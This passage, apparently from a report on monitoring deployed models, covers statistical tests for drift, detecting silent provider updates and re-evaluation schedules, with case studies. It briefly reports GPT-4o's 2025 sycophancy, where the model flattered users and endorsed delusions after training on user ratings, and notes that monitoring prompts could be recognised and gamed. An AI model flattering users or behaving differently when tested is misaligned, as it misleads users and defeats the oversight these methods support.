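The company raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 21%. The formula allows a false alarm with probability 0.05 / [k(k + 1)] in week k, and these probabilities add up to at most 5% over any number of weeks. The alarm should come after about four weeks if the true error rate is 30%, and after about 31 weeks if it is 25%. The confidence sequences that statisticians use in practice are usually narrower and would trigger the alarm sooner.

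More refined methods also detect larger problems sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) concludes that the expected delay is shorter when a shift raises the model's average loss by more. The method is designed for changes that happen partway through monitoring, which an average over the whole period is slow to reveal. If the company's error rate stayed at 16% for 50 weeks and then jumped to 30%, the overall average would take another 28 weeks to reach 21%. The method avoids this problem by using intervals that start from the latest request and work backwards.

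All of these tests need labels or another reliable measure of loss, and they assume that the labelled requests are a random sample. If the company labels only the conversations that customers complain about, the estimated error rate will be too high from the first week, and a later increase may only mean that customers are complaining more.

### Chatbot prompts over time and between places

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies some of these measures to real conversations. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 English conversations and used only the first prompt and reply from each.

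The researchers created 192 settings in which a model trains on one group of prompts and answers prompts from another. The groups differed by time, type of user (how early people joined and how much they used the service) or location (nine places, including Tokyo, Paris and California). They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

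In each setting, Seegmiller and Preum compared a model trained on mismatched prompts with one trained on prompts from the same group as the test. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which is the study's headline "73% average loss". This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, and the mismatched model could lose narrowly each time and still give acceptable answers.

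| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | Mean MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

For comparison, random samples of prompts from the whole collection had a mean MAUVE of 0.96, so prompts did change over time. But the effect on performance was modest. The model with older data won 37% of the comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each have won about 41%. It tended to do worse as the gap between training and test grew.

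MAUVE did not predict the damage across the three kinds of difference. Types of user differed slightly less than periods did on MAUVE, but the mismatched model lost about twice as often when the difference was in user type. The design of the study probably explains some of this. For time, both models trained on prompts from the first period onwards, and the matching model's data continued up to the test period, so the two models learned from much of the same period. For users and places, their training data came from separate groups, so the table can't show whether a new group of users is more harmful than the passage of a year.

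Near-copies of prompts may also have widened the gap for users and places. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts, but they noticed that heavy users often sent many variations of one template. If some variations were in the matching model's training data and others were in the test data, that model would have had an advantage on the test.

The very low MAUVE scores between places partly reflect differences in language. Although the researchers selected English conversations, one of their example Paris prompts is in French. They also mention dialects and cultural differences. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained in Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with the usual 88%.

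Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of difference to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and include more instructions about format. The researchers chose prompts that were especially typical of the change, so the pairs exaggerate how different the groups were overall. The models were also much smaller than the leading chatbots, and each was trained on at most 10,000 prompts. A company with a narrow, specially trained assistant has more reason to worry about these results than the maker of a large general model.

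### Patient outcomes as labels

Hospitals can get labels more easily than chatbot companies can, because many hospital models predict events that staff will record anyway, such as a death or a long stay. These labels sometimes take months to arrive.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Without using labels, its monitoring system detected significant changes in patients' demographics, the type of hospital, where patients were admitted from and important laboratory tests. Updating the model with newer data when the system detected a shift significantly improved predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and so did transfer learning, in which a model trained at some hospitals gets further training for another.

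The researchers used the inputs to decide when to retrain, but they needed patients' outcomes to tell whether retraining had helped. The study covers general internal medicine in one city, and the pandemic changed hospital admissions unusually fast. A slower or less visible change might not trigger the same system. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring of this kind can miss changes that matter to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires data that a hospital may not have in time.

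Waiting for outcomes can also be harmful. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the pandemic. The hospital temporarily switched the model off. Staff could count the extra alerts immediately, but checking each one against the patient's final diagnosis would have taken longer.

Outcomes can also be misleading once doctors act on a model's predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record will show a high predicted risk and a good outcome, which looks like an error. The model could therefore seem less accurate as it becomes more useful. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording which treatments followed a warning, or by comparing the results with those of the silent trial, when nobody acted on the predictions.

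## Detecting a change in the deployed model itself

The support company in the previous example assumed that its model had stayed the same while its customers' questions changed. But a company that rents a model from a provider can also send the same kinds of requests every month and start getting worse answers because the provider has changed something.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups such changes by where they occur. The provider may change the model's weights, for example by retraining it, which can cause forgetting, or by quantising it, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. It may also keep the weights and change the system around them, such as the safety filters, the rule that decides which model handles a request, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each request). A chatbot can also behave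 differently from the same model reached through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. New serving software or hardware can also affect the answers, even if nobody meant to change them.

Users often can't tell from a model's name that the model has changed. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study also offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a full list of which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one that went through its safety tests.

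### Comparing results prompt by prompt

A customer can check whether the deployed model has changed by saving a set of prompts with known answers and rerunning them from time to time. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in what users ask can't affect the result.

Suppose a company runs 500 prompts in May and again in June. In June the model gets 30 prompts wrong that it got right in May, and 15 right that it had got wrong. It therefore answers 15 fewer prompts correctly, and its accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points.

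McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the other 455 prompts, because their results are the same in both months. If the model's accuracy hadn't changed, each of the 45 flipped results would have been equally likely to go either way. With b results that went from right to wrong and c that went from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0.

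Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the drop is probably real. With 45 flips, it is the smallest drop that would reach the usual 5% significance level.

The totals would be much less convincing without the results for each prompt. If the 80% and 77% accuracies had come from two separate sets of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.6 points, and a 3-point drop could easily have been due to chance. Using the same prompts both times reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, because most prompts that are hard in May are also hard in June.

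*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that tests only whether the model has become worse. The test treats each flip as a fair coin toss and calculates the chance that at least 30 of the 45 would go from right to wrong, which is 1.8%. A team should choose this version before seeing the results, because switching to it afterwards halves the p-value without adding evidence.

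Kübler and colleagues tested the method on open models, using about 25,000 questions. The table shows four comparisons with the original set-up of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What changed | Results that flipped | Change in accuracy | p, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Model quantised to 8 bits | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
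| Same weights, with less precise working memory | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The last two versions flipped about the same number of results, but only one of them was less accurate. The company therefore needs to count separately how many results went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

The paper's claim that the method can detect a drop of 0.3 points calls for some caution. That result came from a larger Llama model tested on about 20,000 questions. Two of the researchers' three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values just below 0.05, and the third gave 0.08. The researchers flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

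A company can save money by leaving out prompts whose results almost never flip. When Kübler and colleagues ran the Llama model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions, with some randomness added, the results for 5,604 questions never changed. Without those questions, the test still caught 86–89% of the flips in two altered versions of the model. The shorter test suits small changes to the model, since a larger change might also flip results that were previously stable.

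### Random variation between runs

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Most services choose each word partly at random, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the underlying probabilities also fluctuate. They depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing and which hardware handles the request.

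Random flips are equally likely to go either way, so they don't make McNemar's test raise more false alarms than it should. But they can hide a real drop. Suppose the model gets 50 of the 500 prompts right only half the time. Two runs of the unchanged model will disagree on about 25 of these, and these flips alone will give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of one point. If the company runs every prompt ten times each month and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

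McNemar's test works only for single right-or-wrong results. For averages, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the May and June scores of individual prompts thousands of times and counts how often this produces a drop at least as large as the real one. Ten runs of one prompt still count as one prompt, because they don't show how the model handles other questions.

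The company should also compare the model with itself before looking for changes. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two samples from the same model should show no difference beyond noise. Samples taken on different days and at different times will also include the ordinary variation in the service.

If another AI model grades the answers, the company should save the May answers and regrade them with the June ones, since the grader may have changed too. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases mostly cancel out if they are the same before and after.

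Kaplan's experiments also show that detecting a change can depend on the model's settings. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with optional step-by-step reasoning, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's responses to harmful requests and to questions about its own power and human oversight hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that runs its prompts only in the default setting could miss such a change, which would affect customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

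### Cheap checks between full tests

Frequent tests are expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Their own method sends the single letter "x" and requests only the first token of the reply and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. It repeats this many times and tests whether the average log probabilities have changed. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In tests on small open models that the researchers had altered slightly, the method detected the changes at least as well as the algebra questions did.

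The team monitored 189 model services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of the four providers whose responses the paper describes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details.

This method can't show whether the answers became better or worse, and only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the output. It looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model noticeably changes how often each appears. A company could use either method to monitor a model and run its full prompt set when the method detects a change.

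### How a fixed prompt set ages

The prompts have to stay the same for the comparison to work, but they become less relevant as users start to ask about other things.

Contamination is a risk even if the company never publishes its prompts, because the company sends the whole set to the provider at every test. A provider that trains on its customers' requests could end up training on the test, and the inflated score could hide a real decline. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could deliberately recognise monitoring prompts and give consistent answers only to those, though it would risk its reputation.

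To limit both problems, the company can replace a few prompts at a time, as LiveBench does, and run the new ones alongside the old ones at least once before retiring any. It can also hold back a random part of the original set. If the model later does clearly better on the used prompts than on the held-back ones, contamination is the likely reason.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed GPT-4 had become worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the researchers knew the models differed and wanted to find out how. The table shows some results from the revised paper.

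| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Wrote code that passed once any extra text was gone | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Counted "happy numbers" correctly (an exercise in squaring digits) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

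Individual answers changed more than some of the accuracy scores did. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, even though 27.9% of its answers changed.

The researchers also measured random variation by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. The two versions' answers differed from each other on 27%, far more than random variation could explain.

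Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon replied to the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that people were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. A model's ability is what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular one. Developers regularly fine-tune chatbots, and fine-tuning can change how a chatbot responds without removing what it learned earlier.

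Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that every number in the original prime test was prime. They tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". By their account, neither version was checking for divisors. They also objected that the coding test checked only whether the output ran unedited. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their revised paper, GPT-4's coding score rose between March and June instead of falling.

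The revised prime test has 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and the March GPT-4 still scored 84%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's reply because the two teams chose different non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the non-primes in the range have one, and many are obviously even. A model that spotted the easy cases and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on the revised test and fail Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version did get worse at following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and the average response shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

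Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changed behaviour can do as much harm as lost ability, for example if a company's software expects answers in a particular format. A fixed prompt set should therefore score format and content separately, as in the two coding rows of the table.

These versions are long out of date, but the problem remains. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months.

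### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

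According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests of the updated model before release generally went well. These included fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and chat, and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update.

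The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. It uses the same kind of ratings to judge new models in trials, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release, even if user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates.

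### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in how the company served the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across servers.
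- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change to the software that picks each token, made at about the same time, exposed a fault in a compiler. The system sometimes discarded the likeliest token.

Anthropic normally tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Its benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The complaints were also confusing, since some users had serious problems while others had none.

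A fixed prompt set would probably have missed the first fault for weeks. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, only about four of 500 prompts would have reached them. If half of those answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.4 points. In the worst hour, about 80 prompts would have reached the wrong servers, and the same failure rate would have lowered the score by eight points. Even then, the result would have depended on how the company sent its prompts, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. A test that sent all its prompts in one conversation could have missed the fault entirely or made it seem to affect every request. Separate conversations spread over the day would have given a better estimate.

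Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also added a check for unexpected characters that runs before new software goes live.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar problem arose in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, although the model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the program respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the program keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short,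 which made its code worse.

None of this affected the API, so rerunning a fixed prompt set there would have detected nothing. A customer would have had to run the set through Claude Code with the default settings. Even then, single questions would have missed the second fault, which appeared only when someone returned to an old session.

Anthropic had expected the first change to lower quality slightly, but users objected more than it expected. The other two changes passed its tests. Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the new line in the system prompt. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many items that evaluation had, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is.

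The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce any change that might reduce quality gradually. It also wants more staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because a separate experiment and a display change had hidden the second fault during its own testing.

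## How often to evaluate again

A score can go out of date even when the model and its software stay the same, so testing only after they change is not enough. Scores go stale when they become worse at predicting present performance as the test data age. Supporters of continual evaluation want to keep collecting and scoring new rounds for as long as people use a model. Their case depends on how quickly scores go stale and whether a new round is worth its cost.

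### How quickly scores go stale

In an October 2026 preprint, Thomas and colleagues measured staleness by running 19 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families on 12 datasets whose items carry dates. The 19 include six Qwen models that they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The tasks included answering biomedical questions, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws.

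For each model and dataset, the researchers scored each year or month of items separately, then used the score from one period as the prediction for a later one. For example, if a model scores 74% on patents from 2018 and 71% on patents from 2020, the prediction is off by three points.

The errors grew steadily with the age of the test data, both across ages of one to eight years and across ages of one to 48 months. Large errors grew the most. The 90th-percentile error was 2.5 points higher with four-year-old data than with one-month-old data.

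The two GPT-5.6 models improved over time on news questions but declined on citations, so old scores can be too low or too high. In both cases, the most recent year's score was the best predictor of the next year's.

Staleness was much greater on LiveCodeBench, the collection of dated programming problems. Thomas and colleagues used its public results for 28 models and merged the models into 20 families so that near-identical ones wouldn't dominate. A score from the previous month was wrong by 8.2 points on average, and a score from a year earlier by 18.7 points.

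How often to evaluate again also depends on the subject. When the researchers used five-year-old test results on general web text to choose between two sets of training data, they picked the better set only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. On biomedical and arXiv papers, old results were about as reliable as new ones.

### Forecasting the next score

Most benchmarks combine items of all ages into one score. To represent this practice, Thomas and colleagues predicted each new score from the mean of all earlier ones. They compared this mean with a persistence forecast, which predicts that the next score will equal the most recent one, and with several time-series forecasting methods. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

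| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Persistence reduced the error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. Chronos-2, a large model trained to forecast many kinds of time series, was only slightly better than persistence on yearly data, but every time-series method clearly beat persistence on monthly data.

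Exponential smoothing is the simplest of these methods to explain. After each round, it updates the forecast:

new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is the persistence forecast. With a smaller α, older scores still count, but less with every round, so the forecast doesn't jump whenever one month's items happen to be unusually hard.

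#### Choosing between models

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts lead to better choices of model. For each forecasting method, they chose the model with the highest forecast from a shortlist, then checked which model did best in the next period. On yearly data, using persistence or Chronos-2 led to the best model more often than using the mean of past scores. It also roughly halved the share of cases where the chosen model was more than two accuracy points below the best one.

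The mean failed most badly on the task of predicting a paper's arXiv subject code from its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest mean score in all 11 years the researchers tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, and those scores kept its mean the highest.

On monthly data, however, persistence was worse than the mean at choosing models, even though its forecasts were more accurate. Suppose model A will score 72% next month and model B 70%. Their averages over the past two years are 80% and 78%, and their scores last month were 70% and 71%. The mean correctly picks A although its forecasts are 8 points too high, while persistence picks B although its forecasts are within 2 points.

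| | Model A | Model B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of past scores | 80% | 78% | A |
| Persistence | 70% | 71% | B |
| Next month's score | 72% | 70% | |

The mean is off by eight points for both models but still ranks them correctly. Persistence is off by only two points for one model and one point for the other, but the errors are in opposite directions, so it ranks the worse model higher.

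Thomas and colleagues therefore split each forecast error into a shared part, which is the average error over all 19 models in that period, and a part specific to one model. Only the model-specific part can change the ranking. Removing the shared part shrank persistence's monthly advantage over the mean from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept more of its advantage, which fell from 38.2% to 23.3%, and it did improve the monthly choice of model.

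#### Limits of the experiments

The improvement on yearly data is only about one point of accuracy. That could matter when two models have similar scores, but it won't change many other decisions. The forecasts cover only one period ahead and need at least five years or 12 months of earlier scores, which few new benchmarks have.

A more serious limit is that many of the test items are older than the models. Four of the 12 datasets end in 2022 or earlier, before any of the 19 models came out, so the models' training data may often have covered the "future" period in these experiments. The results show how performance varies with the date of the items, but performance after a model's release could change faster or slower.

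Thomas and colleagues found more direct evidence in LiveCodeBench. Persistence reduced the error by 45% when they used all the problems, and still by 39% when they used only problems published after each model's training cutoff. Contamination of old problems may therefore explain some of the advantage, but probably not most of it.

### Fresh data or more data

The latest round is the least out of date, but it has fewer items than all the rounds combined. Suppose a company tests the same model on 200 new items every quarter. The model's true accuracy is 80%, 76% and 72% in the first three quarters, and it will be 68% next quarter.

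A forecast can be wrong because it uses old data (bias) or because each round is a small sample (variance). The expected squared error combines the two:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

A score from 200 items has a variance of p(1 − p)/200, which is about 9 squared points here and about 10 for the latest score. As a forecast, the latest score is four points too high on average, so its expected squared error is 16 + 10 = 26. The mean of the three scores has a variance of only 3 but is eight points too high, so its expected squared error is 64 + 3 = 67. If accuracy had instead stayed at 76% throughout, neither forecast would be biased, and the expected squared error would be 3 for the mean and 9 for the latest score.

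| Forecast | Prediction after 80, 76 and 72 | Squared error if accuracy falls to 68 | Squared error if accuracy stays at 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three | 76 | 67 | 3 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = ½ | 75 | 53 | 3 |
| Latest score | 72 | 26 | 9 |
| Straight line | 68 | 22 | 21 |

The straight line is right on average when accuracy falls, but it predicts only slightly better than the latest score because it magnifies sampling error. If accuracy stays the same, its predictions are by far the worst. This may be why straight lines did poorly on the yearly data of Thomas and colleagues.

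The latest score beats the mean if accuracy changes by more than about 1.4 points a quarter. With 50 items per round, the change would have to exceed 2.8 points, and with 2,000 items only 0.45. Monthly rounds usually have fewer items than yearly ones, and accuracy changes less between them. Both are reasons to use more of the older scores, which probably explains why exponential smoothing beat persistence on monthly data but not on yearly data.

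### Letting the data choose the window

A company doesn't know in advance how fast its model's accuracy will change, so it can't calculate the best number of rounds to combine. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes a rule for choosing this number, called the window, from the scores. The rule estimates a model's current accuracy, not its accuracy next quarter.

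This difference affects which window is best. In the third quarter of the example, the true accuracy is 72%. Estimating it from the latest round alone gives an expected squared error of 10, compared with 9 from the latest two rounds together and 19 from all three. Including the second quarter adds a little bias but removes more variance.

The rule has four steps:

1. For each window of the k latest periods, calculate the average score, m(k).
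2. Calculate a margin for chance, c(k), which shrinks as the window includes more items.
3. Estimate the bias, b(k), by comparing the window with every shorter window i. The estimate is the largest value of |m(k) − m(i)| − c(k) − c(i), or zero if they are all negative.
4. Choose the window with the smallest b(k) + c(k).

The third step treats a difference between two windows as bias only if it is too large to be chance. With the settings that Han and colleagues use in their experiments, the margin is

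c(k) = v × √(2 ln 20 / B),

where B is the number of items in the window and v is the standard deviation of the individual results.

For the company, the margins are 7.8 points for one quarter, 5.4 for two and 4.3 for three. The three-quarter average differs from the latest score by four points, much less than the 12.1 points their margins add up to. The rule therefore finds no bias, combines all three quarters and estimates an accuracy of 76%, four points too high. With the same measured scores, the company would need about 2,200 items a quarter for the rule to leave out the first quarter. The margins keep the rule from reacting to chance, but with the small rounds that many companies can afford, the rule can keep stale data for too long.

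Han and colleagues prove that the rule's error is very likely to be at most three times the smallest possible sum of bias and margin. In the example this limit is about 23 points, so the guarantee is not much use with 200 items. It is more useful for showing how the method behaves as conditions change. If each period supplies one item and accuracy drifts by at most Δ per period, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3). With drift eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large. The rule comes close to this performance without needing Δ as an input.

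Han and colleagues compare two models by applying the rule to the difference between the models' losses on the same items. If new items are harder for both models by the same amount, the difference stays the same, so older items remain useful for longer. They choose among many models by running a knockout tournament in which the winner of each pair advances.

The tournament was tested on two real series. In one, the models estimated each week what share of machine-learning papers on arXiv were about deep learning, and that share changed slowly. In the other, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai each month, and those prices changed abruptly. The table shows the average squared errors (lower is better), on a different scale for each series.

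| Window for choosing a model | arXiv papers, by week | Dubai prices, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive window was close to the best fixed window on the housing data and less close on the arXiv data. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The method's main benefit is avoiding a very bad choice of window. However, it ignores regular patterns because it can only extend its window backwards from the present. A tax-software firm, for example, would do better to compare this April with last April than with March.

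### Fixed dates, alarms and model changes

A team can test on fixed dates, after an alarm from its monitoring system, or after each change to the model. Thomas and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect when scores are out of date and then collect new data, but they did not test such a system. Their results show that older scores are worse, but not how often any particular team should test.

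| When to test | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | Finds problems that nobody suspected | A change soon after one round, until the next |
| After an alarm | Puts money into testing when something seems to have changed | Concept shift, if the inputs look the same as before |
| After a model change | Can find forgetting before users do | Changes in the data, and changes the provider doesn't announce |

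Testing on fixed dates also produces evenly spaced scores, which are easier to use in forecasts. If a team tests only after alarms, its scores come mostly from periods when something seemed wrong, so their average tends to be too low.

The interval between scheduled evaluations should depend on how precisely each round measures accuracy. With 200 items per round, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The company in the example loses four points a quarter, so one new round can't reliably show the drop. The loss is clear after three quarters, when it reaches 12 points. Testing every month with equally small rounds would help only if the company combined several months of results.

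Retesting after a model change takes less work because it can reuse old items. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a system that saves each confirmed failure, along with the language and software version in which it occurred. After a repair, the team reruns the saved failures on the new version to check that old faults haven't come back.

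Meng tried the system on a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution, using 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but this average hides differences between languages. On five of the questions, the best and worst languages were at least three points apart, and in one case nine. The pilot had only 81 answers and did not test whether the system reduces failures over time.

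Saved failures are a poor measure of overall progress. They contain only items that an earlier version got wrong, so if answers vary at random, even an unchanged model will get some of them right on the next run. They also can't show whether a new version fails on items the old one answered correctly, so a team should rerun a random sample of those items too.

These ways of timing tests work best together. A team could run a small round on fixed dates, collect extra items when monitoring triggers an alert, and rerun saved items after every change to the model or its software.

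### Objections to continual evaluation

#### Cost

New rounds take money and skilled work, and a tight schedule can make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the evaluations by letting staff find out more about what the model could do. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

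One way to make frequent rounds easier is to replace only part of the test each time, as LiveBench does. But some tests take months to prepare whatever their size, and a careful result may be more useful than a rushed one even if it arrives late. It is better to test more often only where an outdated score could lead to a wrong decision. A new round will probably not change which of two models a company buys if one leads by 20 points on a subject that changes slowly, but it easily could if the lead is two points and the latest test is four years old.

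#### Lost comparability

If every round has new items, a higher score may only mean that the items were easier. Researchers can partly correct for this by using models tested in both rounds to link the scores. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the ranking of models barely changed, so supporters of continual evaluation could argue that new items make scores only slightly less comparable.

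The new ImageNet photographs came from about the same time as the originals, so the stable ranking shows that model rankings can hold when a test gets modestly harder, not that they will hold through years of change in the data. On the arXiv task, the leading model changed with the date of the papers. A comparison on the old data would have given consistent results but picked the wrong model for most later years.

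A more practical solution is to keep a core of old items unchanged and add new ones each round. For example, each round could have 100 core items and 200 new ones. The team reports the two scores separately because comparing them helps explain what has happened.

| Core score | Score on new items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Lower | The data have changed, or the new items are harder |
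| Lower | Same | The model has forgotten older material, or some core answers are out of date |
| Lower | Lower | The model, or the software around it, has become worse |
| Higher | Same | The core has leaked into the training data, or the model has improved only on older material |

Like any fixed prompt set, the core will become less reliable over time, so the team should keep it private and recheck its answers. The core can show whether a model has kept its old abilities, but the new items better predict how it will do next.

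#### A moving target

Developers may complain that they can't aim at a test that keeps changing, and that its publisher can influence who wins by choosing what to add. This worry has some basis in practice, since Artificial Analysis's revisions to its index in September 2026 erased Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

Updating a benchmark lets it reflect changes in what users ask a model. A company whose customers have started to ask about a new product needs to know how its assistant handles those questions, and an unchanged test can't measure this. Publishers can also keep the update procedure fixed while the items change. If they announce in advance where new items will come from, how many they will add and when they will remove old ones, they have much less room to favour a particular model.

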